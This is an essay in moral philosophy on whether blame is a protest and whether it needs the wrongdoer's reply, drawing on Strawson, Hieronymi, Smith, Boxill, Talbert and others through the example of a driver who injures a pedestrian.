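# Blame as moral protest, and whether it needs the wrongdoer's reply

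## Blame, and whether it needs an answer

Blame is a negative response, felt or expressed, to someone for a wrong, and it goes beyond judging that they did it. People blame politicians for their policies, friends for indiscretions and themselves for letting others down. Philosophers have mostly asked which reactions count as blame and when it is appropriate. Since the 1980s they have also disagreed about whether blame needs an answer from the wrongdoer.

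This section sets aside the causal sense of "blame", in which people say that a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour, or the cat for a broken vase, and mean only that it was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Blame* (2014) contrasts this with interpersonal blame, which a person gives up in forgiving someone. The person who forgives still thinks that the other caused the harm.

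Suppose a driver in a hurry knows that people might be on a crossing but doesn't slow down, and he injures a pedestrian. She resents him for it. Most philosophical disagreements about blame can be put as questions about her resentment.

### Blaming and judging

She could simply judge that he acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared some moral judgments to grading apples. A teacher who writes in a reference that a student's prose is poor has graded the student without blaming anyone. Smart thought blame was this kind of grade plus the implication that the person was responsible.

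Judging that someone is responsible for a wrong still seems too little to count as blame. A criminal may recognise that his partner's crime was wrong and that the partner was fully responsible for it, yet admire the skill involved. An outraged observer may make the same judgment, but only the observer blames the partner. The philosopher Gary Watson complained that accounts which reduce blame to judgment make people into "moral clerks" who record faults from a distance.

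There is less agreement about what has to be added. R. Jay Wallace adds an emotion, namely resentment, indignation or guilt. George Sher objects that a person can blame Nero for the burning of Rome and feel nothing, so he instead adds a desire that the wrongdoer had not acted as he did. T. M. Scanlon adds a change in the blamer's relationship with the wrongdoer, such as a withdrawal of trust. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, argue that all cases share a core, which is an aversive attitude based on a judgment that the other person is blameworthy. The aversion may be slight, as in a reader's disapproval of a character in a novel, but someone who is indifferent does not blame. A person with this attitude is disposed to respond in ways such as rebuking the wrongdoer, protesting or asking for an apology, but may do none of these out of fear or prudence.

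Hanna Pickard objects to the second half of this core, pointing out that people sometimes blame others whom they know to be blameless. Brink and Nelkin think that blame tends to fade once the blamer recognizes that the other person is blameless. That is probably true in most cases, though people can hold a grudge after the reasons for it are gone. The arguments about protest do not depend on settling this disagreement. They require only that blame is more than a judgment and that a person can blame someone without saying anything.

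### Reactive attitudes and the objective attitude

Much of the modern discussion descends from a lecture that the British philosopher P. F. Strawson gave in 1962 on whether determinism, if true, would make blame and punishment unjustified. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, proposed to look first at what people feel when they deal with one another directly. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he observed, it may hurt as much as if he did it in contempt, but I will resent only the second. I resent the attitude that the act displays. Philosophers now use the term "quality of will" for the regard or disregard for others that an agent's conduct expresses. The pedestrian would have been hurt just as badly if the driver's brakes had failed, but she would have had no cause to resent him.

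Strawson called such emotions reactive attitudes. *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason 2013) describes them as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show to each other and to themselves. They include gratitude and forgiveness, but those that matter for blame are resentment, which the victim feels, indignation, which others feel on the victim's behalf, and guilt, which the wrongdoer feels. On Strawson's account, all of them rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard. He thought the three could hardly be separated in practice. Someone who resented every slight to himself but was never indignant for anyone else would be a "moral solipsist", and Strawson doubted that such a person was more than a conceptual possibility. So a bystander who saw the driver run the crossing is also involved. She and the pedestrian belong to the moral community, the people who hold one another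 to moral norms.

Two sorts of plea can dispel resentment. The first is an excuse. The driver may say that his brakes failed, or that another car pushed him onto the crossing. This shows that he could have had all the regard for her that she could ask and still have injured her, and he remains someone she could resent on another occasion. The second, which Watson calls an exemption, applies if the driver turns out to be a small child or a man in the grip of a delusion. An exemption concerns the agent more than the act, and it suspends the demand for regard altogether.

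Strawson thought that people tend to take what he called the objective attitude toward those who are exempt. They see the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The attitude may include fear, pity or some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. It also excludes real argument, so that, in Strawson's phrase, one can fight such a person but not quarrel with him. Anyone can also take this view of a normal adult for a while, as a traffic engineer does when studying the driver's habits in order to redesign the crossing. Strawson claimed that nobody can keep it up for long with everyone, because ordinary relationships consist partly in being open to resentment and gratitude.

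### Uptake and moral competence

Suppose the pedestrian tells the driver what she thinks of him. Philosophers use the term "uptake" for the response that blame seeks from its target. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, finds wide agreement that uptake consists in sincere acknowledgment of fault, typically guilt that the wrongdoer expresses in an apology and amends. This acknowledgment has to come from the wrongdoer. If a mother demands that her children clean their rooms and their grandmother does it for them, the rooms are clean but the children haven't done what their mother demanded. Similarly, a passer-by's apology would not give the pedestrian what she was asking for, and neither would a cheque from the driver's insurer if the driver didn't mean it as an acknowledgment of fault.

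Several philosophers build their accounts of blame around this exchange. Michael McKenna treats it as a conversation. In his example, which Brink and Nelkin retell, Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne responds with blame, and Leslie then accounts for herself by admitting the offence and asking for forgiveness. Miranda Fricker, in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), also treats blame that one person communicates to another as the basic case. She thinks the point of such blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's, and that remorse shows it has succeeded.

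Not everyone is capable of remorse. Moral competence is the ability to recognise moral reasons and be moved by them, which is distinct from the general ability to reason. Macnamara notes that philosophers generally take psychopaths to have the general ability to reason but lack moral competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* discusses Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, the son of an evil dictator. His father's upbringing has left him a contented sadist who cannot see that what he does is wrong.

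Philosophers who would exempt JoJo give quite different reasons:

- Wolf and others think it unfair to blame someone who could not help having the values he has.
- Watson argues that a moral demand makes sense only if its addressee can understand it, so that blaming such a person loses its point.
- Neil Levy and David Shoemaker hold that someone who cannot grasp a norm cannot flout it. He fails to respect people, which on their view falls short of the disrespect to which blame responds.

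Only Watson's reason for exempting JoJo depends on whether blame needs an answer. Someone who decides that it needs none could still exempt him on either of the other two grounds. Others, such as Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, would not exempt him at all, because they think it is enough for blame, roughly, that an act reflects the agent's own judgments about how other people count.

On the communicative view, blame is a message addressed to the wrongdoer, so its target must be able to take it up. Macnamara turns this into a formal argument that only morally competent agents are candidates for blame. On the protest account, which Pamela Hieronymi, Smith and Talbert have each defended, to blame is to protest what a wrong implies about how its victim may be treated. A message fails if its addressee cannot receive it, but a protest might still succeed if the wrongdoer cannot, because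 the victim and the rest of the moral community can also hear it. Brink and Nelkin reject the protest account, but they offer a good example of such a protest. Many of the people who demonstrated against President Trump's travel ban probably did not expect any response from Trump himself.

Private blame is a problem for both sides of this debate. People blame silently, from far away and long after the event. A man may realise that he has blamed his parents for years, but Brink and Nelkin remark that nobody discovers in this way that he has made a promise, because promising is essentially done in words. They think that protest, too, is essentially something people express, and that blame is not. If they are right, a theorist who calls unspoken resentment a message or a protest needs to explain in what sense it is one.

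### Fitting, useful and permissible

"Blame is pointless here" can mean several things, and arguments go wrong when they confuse these meanings. A response is fitting when its object merits it, whether or not the response does any good. Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, uses the stock example of a bear. The bear is dangerous, so fear of it is fitting. Fear may also make you move suddenly and attract the bear, which is an excellent reason not to be afraid, but the fear is still fitting because the bear is still dangerous. Similarly, it may be morally wrong to laugh at an offensive joke even if the joke is funny.

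The two sorts of reason also affect people differently. Noticing that the bear is dangerous can frighten you straight away, but learning that calm would be safer does not calm you; you have to do something to become calm. If a doctor tells the pedestrian that resentment is slowing her recovery, she has a reason to try to get over it, but she has learned nothing about whether the driver deserves her resentment.

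To be blameworthy, on the usual understanding, is to be someone whom it is fitting to blame. Brink and Nelkin hold that this always gives others some reason to blame, which other considerations can outweigh: the cost to the people involved, for example, or a case for mercy. It may also be impermissible for a particular person to blame. If the pedestrian herself ran the same crossing last week and thought nothing of it, her complaint is hypocritical, and many philosophers would say that she lacks the standing to make it. The driver is no less blameworthy for that, and someone else may say so. (This right to blame is separate from a person's moral standing, meaning her status as someone whose interests and claims count. It is moral standing that the protest theorists have in mind.)

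### The driver, four times over

Hold fixed what happened at the crossing and change only the man.

In one version he is sorry, stops, stays with her, admits that it was his fault and offers to make it good, which is all that uptake could include. Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that when wrongdoers already reproach themselves there may be no grounds for further criticism, since their self-reproach shows that they recognise the other person's moral standing. Perhaps his response then fulfils the purpose of the pedestrian's resentment. But he was sorry before she spoke, so her resentment did not produce the apology, and she may still resent him a month later.

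In another version, he can see why it matters that he hurt her, but he does not care. De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, discusses a dilemma from Benjamin Bagley that applies to this man. If sound reasoning from what already moves him would lead him to appreciate her demand, he has made a mistake in deliberation, and hostility seems excessive. If it would not, addressing him is futile. Is she trying to change him, or does she need to say something whatever he does with it?

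He might instead die that evening, before she has spoken to him. Nothing she says or feels could then reach him, but his death wouldn't change what he did, or the fact that he was as capable of regard for her as anyone when he ran the crossing. People do blame the dead. It is hard to say whether her resentment has lost the person it was addressed to, or was always partly addressed to others, such as the neighbour who tells her that these things happen.

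The last driver has never been able to grasp why other people matter. He can plan a route and knows he may be fined for running a crossing, but he has never seen the fact that it might hurt her as a reason not to. Strawson would have her take the objective attitude toward him and see that he is kept off the road. Whether resentment could also be fitting depends on what thought it contains, and the accounts collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ on this. Peter Graham thinks it contains only the thought that someone has violated a moral requirement of respect, so it may fit this man. Jada Twedt Strabbing adds the thought that the person could have acted with a better will, so on her account it does not fit him. Resenting him may be the same mistake as being angry with a falling branch, although he, unlike the branch, decided to drive on.

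The same questions arise for AI systems, which now act in ways that affect people, sometimes by driving cars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earthquakes and mosquitoes are easy cases. They can cause harm, but nobody can fittingly blame them, because a target of blame must at least be able to reflect, deliberate, decide and determine its own conduct. Children and psychopaths are the hard cases. An AI system that plans a route and produces a fluent apology after a collision does not clearly belong to either group. Uptake, in the relevant sense, includes guilt, and whether any present system can feel guilt or only generate the words for it is in dispute. If blame is a message to the wrongdoer, a pedestrian injured by such a system cannot know whether her resentment makes sense until that dispute is settled. She may not have to wait if blame is protest, provided that what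 the system did implied something about her that she could protest.

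## Hieronymi and Smith on what a wrong says about its victim

If the pedestrian's resentment is a protest, there must be something left to protest once the collision is over. In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) explained what that might be, starting from a puzzle about apologies.

A person who took a pill that removed her resentment would not have forgiven anyone, because forgiving involves changing one's mind about something. But Hieronymi thinks that the person who forgives must hold on to three judgments:

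- The act was a serious wrong.
- The wrongdoer belongs to the moral community, and others can expect him not to do such things.
- The victim has a claim against being treated in this way.

To drop any of these is to excuse or condone the wrong. If the pedestrian accepts her neighbour's remark that these things happen, she no longer takes the wrong seriously. If she decides that nobody could expect better of a man like that, she no longer holds the driver to the standards she applies to other people. If she decides that she has no business being angry because she once ran the same crossing, she gives up her own claim to be treated better. She might feel calmer in any of these cases, but she would not have forgiven him.

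The puzzle is that an apology seems a good reason to stop resenting someone, although it leaves all three judgments in place. When the driver apologises, he agrees that he did wrong, that he should have known better and that she deserved better. If her resentment rested on those judgments alone, his apology would give her no reason to give it up.

David Novitz thought that a victim's compassion for a remorseful offender eventually drives out resentment. Hieronymi objects that the two compete for a person's attention, but both can be justified at once. A wife may understand exactly why her husband was unfaithful, share his misery about it, and be angrier with him because she cares about him. If she forgives him after he apologises, her compassion can't explain the change, since she felt it all along.

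### The claim and the threat

Hieronymi's solution is that resentment also rests on a fourth judgment, that the wrong still makes a threatening claim. The other three judgments normally imply this one. She admits that saying a wrong "makes a claim" is metaphorical.

An action shows what a person values. By not slowing down, the driver showed that he ranked a few minutes of his time above the safety of anyone on the crossing. This implies that it is acceptable to treat the pedestrian this way. Hieronymi calls this implication a claim. Accidents carry no such implication, and she thinks this is why people don't resent them.

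The claim outlasts the act unless something marks the act as wrong. An apology would do this, and punishment, restitution or condemnation by other people might. Suppose the driver goes home without making amends, the police take no interest and the neighbours shrug. Then only the pedestrian's resentment opposes the claim. Hieronymi takes resentment to be a protest against a past action that persists as a present threat.

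Hieronymi uses marriage vows to show how later events can change the significance of something that is already over. If a woman's spouse leaves her, the vows come to mean something different to her, even if she still believes that her spouse was sincere at the wedding. Similarly, the driver's apology does not change what his conduct expressed at the time, but it withdraws the claim, because he no longer stands by it. The threat is then gone, and the pedestrian no longer has grounds for resentment. She can forgive him without compromise, still holding that the act was wrong, that he should have known better and that nobody should treat her like that.

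This threat differs from the danger that the driver will do it again. Several philosophers have treated resentment as a guard against future wrongs, but they have trouble explaining why apologies matter, since even a sincere apology doesn't guarantee future conduct. Hieronymi separates forgiveness from trust, so on her view the pedestrian can forgive the driver and still refuse a lift from him.

She also thinks the protest is against the claim, not its author, so someone can resent what another person did without wanting him to suffer for it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked her whether anger has any point besides protest, since if it does, it could keep some of that point after an apology. Hieronymi granted that frustration, for example, might survive an apology, and she limited her thesis to resentment, so it is not a theory of all blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,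 in a later paper she attributed the force of blame to the judgment that someone has shown ill will.

### What other people can do about it

Aurel Kolnai raised a difficulty for accounts that, like the one so far, involve only two people. If the offender's repentance has already put things right, forgiveness seems to be only noticing that it has. Hieronymi answers that the driver can't withdraw the claim by himself, because he doesn't determine the meaning of his act alone, and the claim persists among the people who know about it. By repenting he joins the pedestrian in rejecting the claim, but she still has to accept his apology and so confirm that his change of heart is real. She also agrees to bear whatever he cannot repair, such as a permanent limp, without further protest.

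Bystanders therefore matter to both Hieronymi and Smith. If the victim refuses a decent apology, the wrongdoer may look to other people to recognise that he has changed. If her neighbours still think less of her, his apology may not be enough, and she could reasonably want some public acknowledgment of the wrong before she forgives him. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that strong community support might allow a victim to forgive someone who never repents. The victim would have to believe that others will acknowledge the wrong whether or not she resents it, that they will still expect better of the wrongdoer, and that she commands respect despite what happened.

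If that is right, the wrongdoer's reply is the usual way to remove the threat, but perhaps not the only way. The act needs to be marked as wrong, and a court or a group of neighbours might do that.

Many victims go on resenting people who are in prison, and they don't seem to be confused. This is a problem for the view that condemnation is enough, which implies that a victim has nothing left to resent once a court has convicted the driver who hurt him and the whole neighbourhood has condemned the driver too. Hieronymi could reply that the claim keeps some of its force for as long as the wrongdoer stands by it, which would explain why an apology can end resentment that a verdict cannot. But that would also make forgiving the unrepentant harder than she suggests. She says that the community's role needs more study.

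Unspoken resentment is awkward for Hieronymi too. If other people still accept the claim, resentment that the pedestrian never expresses will do little to change their minds. At most, it ensures that she has not accepted the claim herself. That may be enough for Hieronymi, who describes resentment as affirming the victim's worth and says nothing that requires an audience, but it makes silent resentment a rather modest protest.

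### Smith's definition

Angela Smith extended the idea from resentment to blame in general in her 2013 chapter *Moral Blame and Moral Protest*. Her Moral Protest Account is a definition of blame, and Macnamara quotes it in full.

On this definition, blaming someone includes judging that she is blameworthy. For Smith, this means judging that she has attitudes that impair her relations with others. The driver's readiness to risk hurting people is such an attitude, and it gives anyone who uses the road a reason to think differently of him.

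The blamer must also modify her own attitudes, intentions and expectations toward the person. The pedestrian might become angry, turn cold, or stop greeting the driver in the street. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Smith requires no particular emotion, which distinguishes her account from Hieronymi's.

These changes count as blame only if the blamer makes them as a way of protesting the moral claim implicit in the other person's conduct. By protesting, Smith means registering and challenging the claim. The claim is a false one about the moral status of the blamer or of someone else, so the bystander who saw the collision can blame the driver in the same sense as the pedestrian can.

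Finally, the protest "implicitly seeks some kind of moral acknowledgment" from the blameworthy person "and/or" from others in the moral community. Hieronymi's account has no such clause. She explains when resentment loses its point and observes that an angry person may want an apology, but she does not make wanting one part of what resentment is.

### What Scanlon and Sher leave out

Smith took the judgment and the change of attitudes from Scanlon, who thinks that the two together are enough for blame. She objects that someone could have both without blaming anyone. In *The Contours of Blame*, the introduction to the volume that includes her chapter, Coates and Tognazzini report her view that marking an impaired relationship is blame only if the person does it as a protest.

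Suppose the pedestrian discovers that the driver works in her building, and she takes his name off the list for shared lifts. She thinks he cares too little about other people and has adjusted her intentions accordingly. Smith would say that she has not blamed him if she dropped him the way one stops using an unreliable plumber, but that she has if she did it because she refuses to let what he did pass as acceptable.

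Smith complains that Scanlon's blamer does not try, even implicitly, to convey to the wrongdoer that she repudiates what he did, or invite him to repair the damage. Wallace similarly worried that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame", but he wanted to restore an emotion. Smith instead adds a communicative aim, which the blamer can have whether she writes a furious letter or stays politely silent.

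Treating blame as protest also helps with an objection that Sher raised against Scanlon. People blame strangers, such as whoever stole their car, and it is hard to see what relationship the theft impaired. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another, and he would have to say this about the driver and the pedestrian, who had never met. Smith still includes impaired relations in her definition, so she faces some of the same problem, but her account depends less on them because a stranger's conduct can imply something false about how he may treat people even if there was never a relationship to damage.

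Sher holds that the desire that the wrongdoer had acted otherwise comes from the blamer's commitment to morality. He thinks this desire, together with the belief that the wrongdoer acted badly, explains why people who blame tend to get angry, rebuke the wrongdoer and ask for apologies. Smith gives the example of the mother of a man who has committed a crime. She may believe that he is to blame for it and wish with all her heart that he had chosen otherwise, yet feel only sorrow and not blame him.

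In earlier work Smith had made the same point about a politician who leads a country into a disastrous war. Anyone with a conscience wishes that he hadn't, but the wish seems to be something over and above the blame. It is also hard to see why a wish about the past should lead to a rebuke, since no rebuke can satisfy it. A protest is aimed at a claim that is still standing, and rebuking someone is an obvious way to challenge one. So the mother would be blaming her son if she told him on a prison visit that he had no right to do what he did, or if she stayed away in order to make that point. (The case can be turned against Scanlon as well. She has surely changed her expectations of her son and her plans for the two of them, and she may have done so without a word or thought of protest.)

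Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, objects to defining blame by its aim. He classes Smith as a functionalist, someone who thinks that blame, like a mousetrap, can be made of anything that does the job. He doubts that all blame has a function. If a woman privately blames herself for a long-past misdeed and dies a few seconds later, her blame does not seem to him to have malfunctioned. This is a good objection to the idea that every instance of blame is useful for something. It is less damaging to Smith if by blame's aim Smith means a desire for acknowledgment, because people can die with their desires unmet. Besides, the dying woman is the wrongdoer, and in blaming herself she acknowledges the wrong.

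### How much of an answer Smith's account requires

Even with the "and/or", Smith holds that blame always seeks moral acknowledgment. She thinks its primary aim is acknowledgment by the wrongdoer, and that it can also have the secondary aim of recognition by the wider moral community. Often both aims are present, but in some cases only the secondary one is. Her example is blame for the slaveholders of the American South before the Civil War, who can no longer acknowledge anything. She says such blame aims for the living to keep acknowledging the terrible wrongs done to particular people.

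So Smith still thinks blame demands an answer, but not necessarily from the wrongdoer. Matthew Talbert goes further and allows blame that seeks no reply from anyone. Smith is closer to the communicative view than the word "protest" might suggest, but Macnamara, who defends that view, objects that the object of a desire built into an emotion should not depend on who is available to satisfy it.

Smith's definition requires the blamer to want an answer, but not to get or even expect one. The pedestrian may be quite sure that the driver will laugh at her and still want him to admit what he did. Macnamara takes Smith to mean that this desire is part of blame itself, rather than a purpose the blamer has in mind, while granting that the text does not always make this clear. On that reading, Smith could say that a person's blame contains the desire even if she sincerely reports that she wants nothing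 from anybody. This protects the definition from many counterexamples, but also makes it hard to test, since the blamer's own testimony no longer settles whether she is looking for a reply.

### Four drivers again

Hieronymi and Smith reach similar verdicts on the driver who stops, stays and apologises. For Hieronymi he has retracted the claim, and for Smith he has given the acknowledgment that is the main aim of blame. If the pedestrian believes him and still resents him a month later, Hieronymi would call her resentment vindictiveness or a lack of self-esteem, which seems harsh on someone who is still on crutches. But Hieronymi's account also allows a gentler explanation. The neighbours may still be telling the pedestrian that she should have looked where she was going, in which case the claim still stands despite his apology.

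If he understands and doesn't care, the claim still stands, and he still endorses it. On Hieronymi's account, the pedestrian has every reason to go on resenting him unless other people mark the act as wrong so firmly that she can stop without giving anything up. On Smith's account, she is still asking him for acknowledgment, and his refusal doesn't make that a mistake.

If the wrongdoer dies that evening, he can never apologise. But an inquest might find him at fault, and friends might stop calling what happened bad luck. On Hieronymi's account, either would help to answer the claim that the wrong makes about its victim. Either would also be the kind of acknowledgment that Smith thinks blame can seek from the community.

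Hieronymi and Smith differ over the driver who has never been able to grasp why other people matter. Hieronymi remarks that people rarely resent harms done by children or "the psychologically infirm", because the claims made by such wrongdoers don't carry enough weight. To resent someone is to treat him as a person whose view of you counts. Hieronymi doesn't settle whether this driver is such a person, but if the pedestrian concludes that he isn't, she has no threatening claim to protest, even if the neighbours can hear her. Smith would not exempt the driver from blame. Because he cannot give the acknowledgment that is the primary aim of the pedestrian's blame, her blame has to depend more on its secondary aim.

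### Whether a secure person has anything to protest

Suppose the pedestrian has never doubted her own worth, her friends and family respect her, and she regards the driver as a fool. It seems absurd to say that a stranger's haste has threatened her, since nobody loses their moral standing because a driver ignored it. Yet her resentment seems as fitting as an anxious person's. If resentment is a response to a threat, it seems she should either feel threatened, which would be a weakness, or stop resenting him.

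Jean Hampton, in work that Hieronymi discusses, accepted something close to this, holding that feeling threatened by a wrong reveals a kind of weakness and that the victim forgives partly by ceasing to feel threatened. Hieronymi disagrees. She argues that adults give children bad advice when they tell them not to care what others think of them, because to disregard someone's evaluation is to disregard the person. If the pedestrian respects the driver as a moral equal, it matters to her that he has valued her wrongly on an important point. She could make herself immune only by ceasing to take him seriously. In a note, Hieronymi adds that the threat lies in the significance of the claim, which comes partly from the significance of the person who made it, and that it need not involve any further harm.

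This answers the charge of weakness and explains why a person may mind a wrong more when it comes from someone she respects. But it doesn't quite show that there is a threat. The pedestrian can take the driver's opinion seriously and still reject it without feeling threatened, as a scientist might with a colleague's mistaken review. Hieronymi concedes that she has been deliberately vague about whether the threat is to the victim's worth, the relationship or something else.

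A better reply uses what she says about the community. The driver cannot reduce the pedestrian's moral standing, but he can affect how far other people recognise it. If he runs the crossing and hurts her, and nobody objects, people in the town have a little more reason to think pedestrians must accept the risk of being hit. The wrong threatens their recognition of her claim, which can be fragile even when her self-respect is secure. A secure person can see this as clearly as anyone else, and may even be better placed to protest, because she isn't asking the neighbours to reassure her.

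This reply is limited because it makes the threat depend on the neighbours. If they all agree from the start that the driver's conduct was unacceptable, the pedestrian has little to defend, but she may still resent him. Smith's wording fits this case better than Hieronymi's, because a person can register and challenge a claim without being in danger from it. The pedestrian can protest simply because the driver's claim about her is false and he has not taken it back, and she may only want him to admit that it isn't true.

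## Boxill and Talbert on protest that asks nothing of the wrongdoer

Suppose the pedestrian no longer wants even an admission from the driver. She is sure he will shrug. The police have closed the file and the neighbours have made up their minds, but she still says that the driver had no right to do it. A practical friend might advise her to campaign for a traffic light or let it go. Two Black American leaders once disagreed about similar advice, with far more at stake, and Matthew Talbert draws on their dispute in his account of blame.

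### Washington and Du Bois

At the turn of the twentieth century, Booker T. Washington urged Black Americans to accept gradual progress and avoid confrontation over civil rights. W. E. B. Du Bois was his most influential critic. Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, points out that they disagreed about whether someone who can do nothing to stop a wrong should protest it anyway, not about whether protest can help to right an injustice.

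Washington objected that a person who keeps "advertising his wrongs" relies on other people's sympathy instead of his own efforts. He thought someone who feels wronged should act, or, if he can't yet, keep quiet and wait for his opportunity. He considered it servile to protest in the meantime.

Du Bois denied that protest is an appeal for sympathy. He thought that people who never openly express their outrage at an injustice will eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they work to end the injustice. In *Of Mr. Booker T. Washington and Others*, Du Bois (1903) called for political power, civil rights and higher education. He objected that Washington's programme practically accepted that Black people were inferior, whereas other peoples at similar moments had learned that self-respect "is worth more than lands and houses".

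Boxill sides with Du Bois. He argues that protest can help to end an injustice, and that it also lets people show that they respect themselves and be sure that they do. A man who keeps quiet out of prudence behaves much like one who has come to believe that he deserves no better, and after enough years he may not be sure which he is. If he speaks up when he will lose something by it and gain nothing, he gives himself evidence that he still believes in his own worth.

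Washington could answer that patient work is also evidence of self-respect. It probably is, but it is weaker evidence, because a person can work hard to improve his position while privately accepting that nobody owes him anything. Du Bois's prediction that the silent will lose their self-respect is more doubtful, since some people seem to keep it for a lifetime without protesting. Boxill's argument doesn't need the prediction, only the claim that protest can reassure the protester even if nobody responds. That claim also answers the charge of servility, because this kind of protest, unlike an appeal for sympathy, may succeed even if nobody sympathises.

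### Talbert's two kinds of blame

Macnamara describes how Talbert, in a 2012 paper, turned Boxill's idea into an account of blame. Talbert accepts that people who blame sometimes make what he calls Watsonian demands, after Gary Watson, and want the wrongdoer to be sorry or to reform. At other times they engage in "Du Boisian protest", without necessarily trying to convert the person who provoked it. A victim may protest simply to affirm her moral standing and strengthen her commitment to it. Her protest may be mostly for herself and others who have suffered the same treatment.

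The label doesn't quite suit Du Bois, who wrote of a "persistent demand for essential equality" and wanted white Americans to meet it. Boxill argued that making such a demand is worthwhile even if everyone refuses it. Talbert goes further, because he thinks some blame makes no demand. He still calls blame communicative, but Macnamara thinks he misdescribes his own view, since on her account communication always seeks some kind of reply.

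Boxill's argument gives the pedestrian a reason to protest, but the reason concerns her and not the driver. A sailor might find it bracing to curse the hurricane that wrecked his boat, and might even learn about his own courage, but the hurricane has not wronged him. Talbert therefore also has to explain who can be a fitting target of this kind of blame.

### Blame that is bound to fail

Many philosophers would limit the targets of blame to people with moral competence. In 2008 Talbert argued against this limit by asking readers to imagine how prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp must have condemned the men who were murdering them. The prisoners were expressing the conviction that nobody may treat people like this, and demanding recognition of their standing as human beings. Hardened executioners were not moved, but Talbert denies that this made the condemnation pointless. Perhaps an executioner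 could still have come to see his crimes for what they were, but Talbert finds it strange to suppose that only this "psychologically improbable possibility of a last-moment conversion" made the prisoners' blame appropriate.

In his 2012 paper, Talbert makes a similar argument about less extreme cases. If the point of blame is to produce contrition, it seems to follow that nobody should have blamed a morally competent wrongdoer who hears the blame and feels no contrition, although nobody could have known this beforehand. A defender might reply that a chance of contrition is enough. But sometimes the blamer firmly believes there is no chance, as the pedestrian might if the driver understands what he did and doesn't care. Talbert finds it implausible that she would be wrong to blame him, and he concludes that blame can be apt even if contrition is "unachieved or unachievable".

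The examples show that blame doesn't have to succeed, or even be likely to. But the executioners were presumably capable of remorse, and Watson and Macnamara reply that someone who will not answer differs in kind from someone who cannot. To extend his conclusion to people without moral competence, Talbert has to show that they can do the sort of thing that blame responds to.

### What a psychopath can judge

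Talbert takes up this task in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (2021), a reply to Dana Nelkin. Both discuss an idealised psychopath who can never see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. He cannot judge that a shopkeeper's moral standing gives him no reason to hold back, because that judgment has moral content and he has no grasp of morality. But he can judge that wanting a beer is a reason to rob the shop, and that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason not to. Talbert thinks acting on such a judgment can convey contempt.

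Nelkin objects that failing to respect someone is very different from disrespecting him. She borrows Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical thoughts are about what tastes good and how to get it. If Psychlops eats a hiker, its behaviour implies that the hiker's death doesn't matter, but Watson calls it ferocious, not malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops does.

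Talbert replies that psychopaths are much more like ordinary wrongdoers than like Psychlops. They live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and do so by weighing many kinds of reasons. They can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it, and they can oppose someone's interests simply because those interests are hers.

He then compares two people who knowingly injure someone to get what they want, without giving much thought to whether the injury is justified. One had the ability to recognise that this was wrong but never used it, and the other is a psychopath who lacked it. They knew the same things about what they were doing and had the same motives. Talbert doesn't see why an ability that made no difference to what happened should make only the first a fit target for resentment.

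This is a serious problem for Nelkin, who describes blameworthy indifference as being aware of something and still not caring. The competent person in Talbert's comparison had the capacity to be aware of the wrong but wasn't. If blame requires actual awareness, many ordinary people who do wrong without realising it will escape blame along with the psychopath. Nelkin might say that neglecting one's moral capacities is itself a fault. But a person can neglect them without knowing it, and in that case the neglect isn't knowing indifference either.

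Nelkin also argues from symmetry. She imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time and likes to be the cause of it. She thinks he isn't kind, because he does nothing for their sake, so a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain shouldn't count as cruel. Talbert grants that the first psychopath may not be kind, but he thinks something like gratitude would still be appropriate. People still feel grateful to a stranger who says helping them was his pleasure, even if they believe him. If the cases are symmetrical, something like resentment would be appropriate toward the psychopath who enjoys other people's pain.

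How much Talbert has shown depends on how much he concedes by saying "something like". He suggests that resentment may contain only the thought that another person has intentionally and unjustifiably treated one in a way one did not deserve. That thought can be true of a psychopath. If Strabbing is right that resentment also contains the thought that the wrongdoer could have acted with a better will, Talbert appeals instead to a closely related emotion, which responds to any generally rational agent who deliberately and unjustifiably sets himself against one's interests. His opponents could accept that this emotion fits the psychopath but deny that feeling it amounts to holding him responsible. The disagreement would then be partly about which emotions should be called blame. This may not matter much to someone who wants to protest, because either emotion could express a protest.

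### Aliens and plants

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker approached the same question by distinguishing three kinds of responsibility. He argued that an attitude may be attributable to someone, because it reflects on who she is, even if it would make no sense to ask her to justify it. If asking does make sense, she is answerable for the attitude. Accountability has more demanding conditions, and Shoemaker complained that Scanlon and his allies ignore this third kind.

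To show why a psychopath might not be accountable, Shoemaker imagined aliens who see moral reasons that humans cannot, such as reasons not to tread on grass. A person who cannot grasp these reasons does not seem to slight the grass by walking on it. Perhaps the psychopath, who cannot grasp why other people's pain matters, does not slight the people he hurts either.

Talbert answered Shoemaker in *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (2012), and in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* (2013) he took up a similar example from Neil Levy. Levy supposes that plants can suffer a morally important kind of harm and that nobody knows it. People who tread on them are surely not blameworthy. Talbert agrees, but he thinks this is because they don't know that they are harming the plants. They accept that they have reasons not to cause pain but don't know that plants can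 feel it, whereas the psychopath knows that he is causing pain and gives that fact no weight.

The example would test Talbert's view only if the person knew that his step would cause a plant severe pain and believed, mistakenly but through no fault of his own, that the pain didn't matter. Talbert thinks the plant, or at least someone concerned for its welfare, could reasonably resent such a person.

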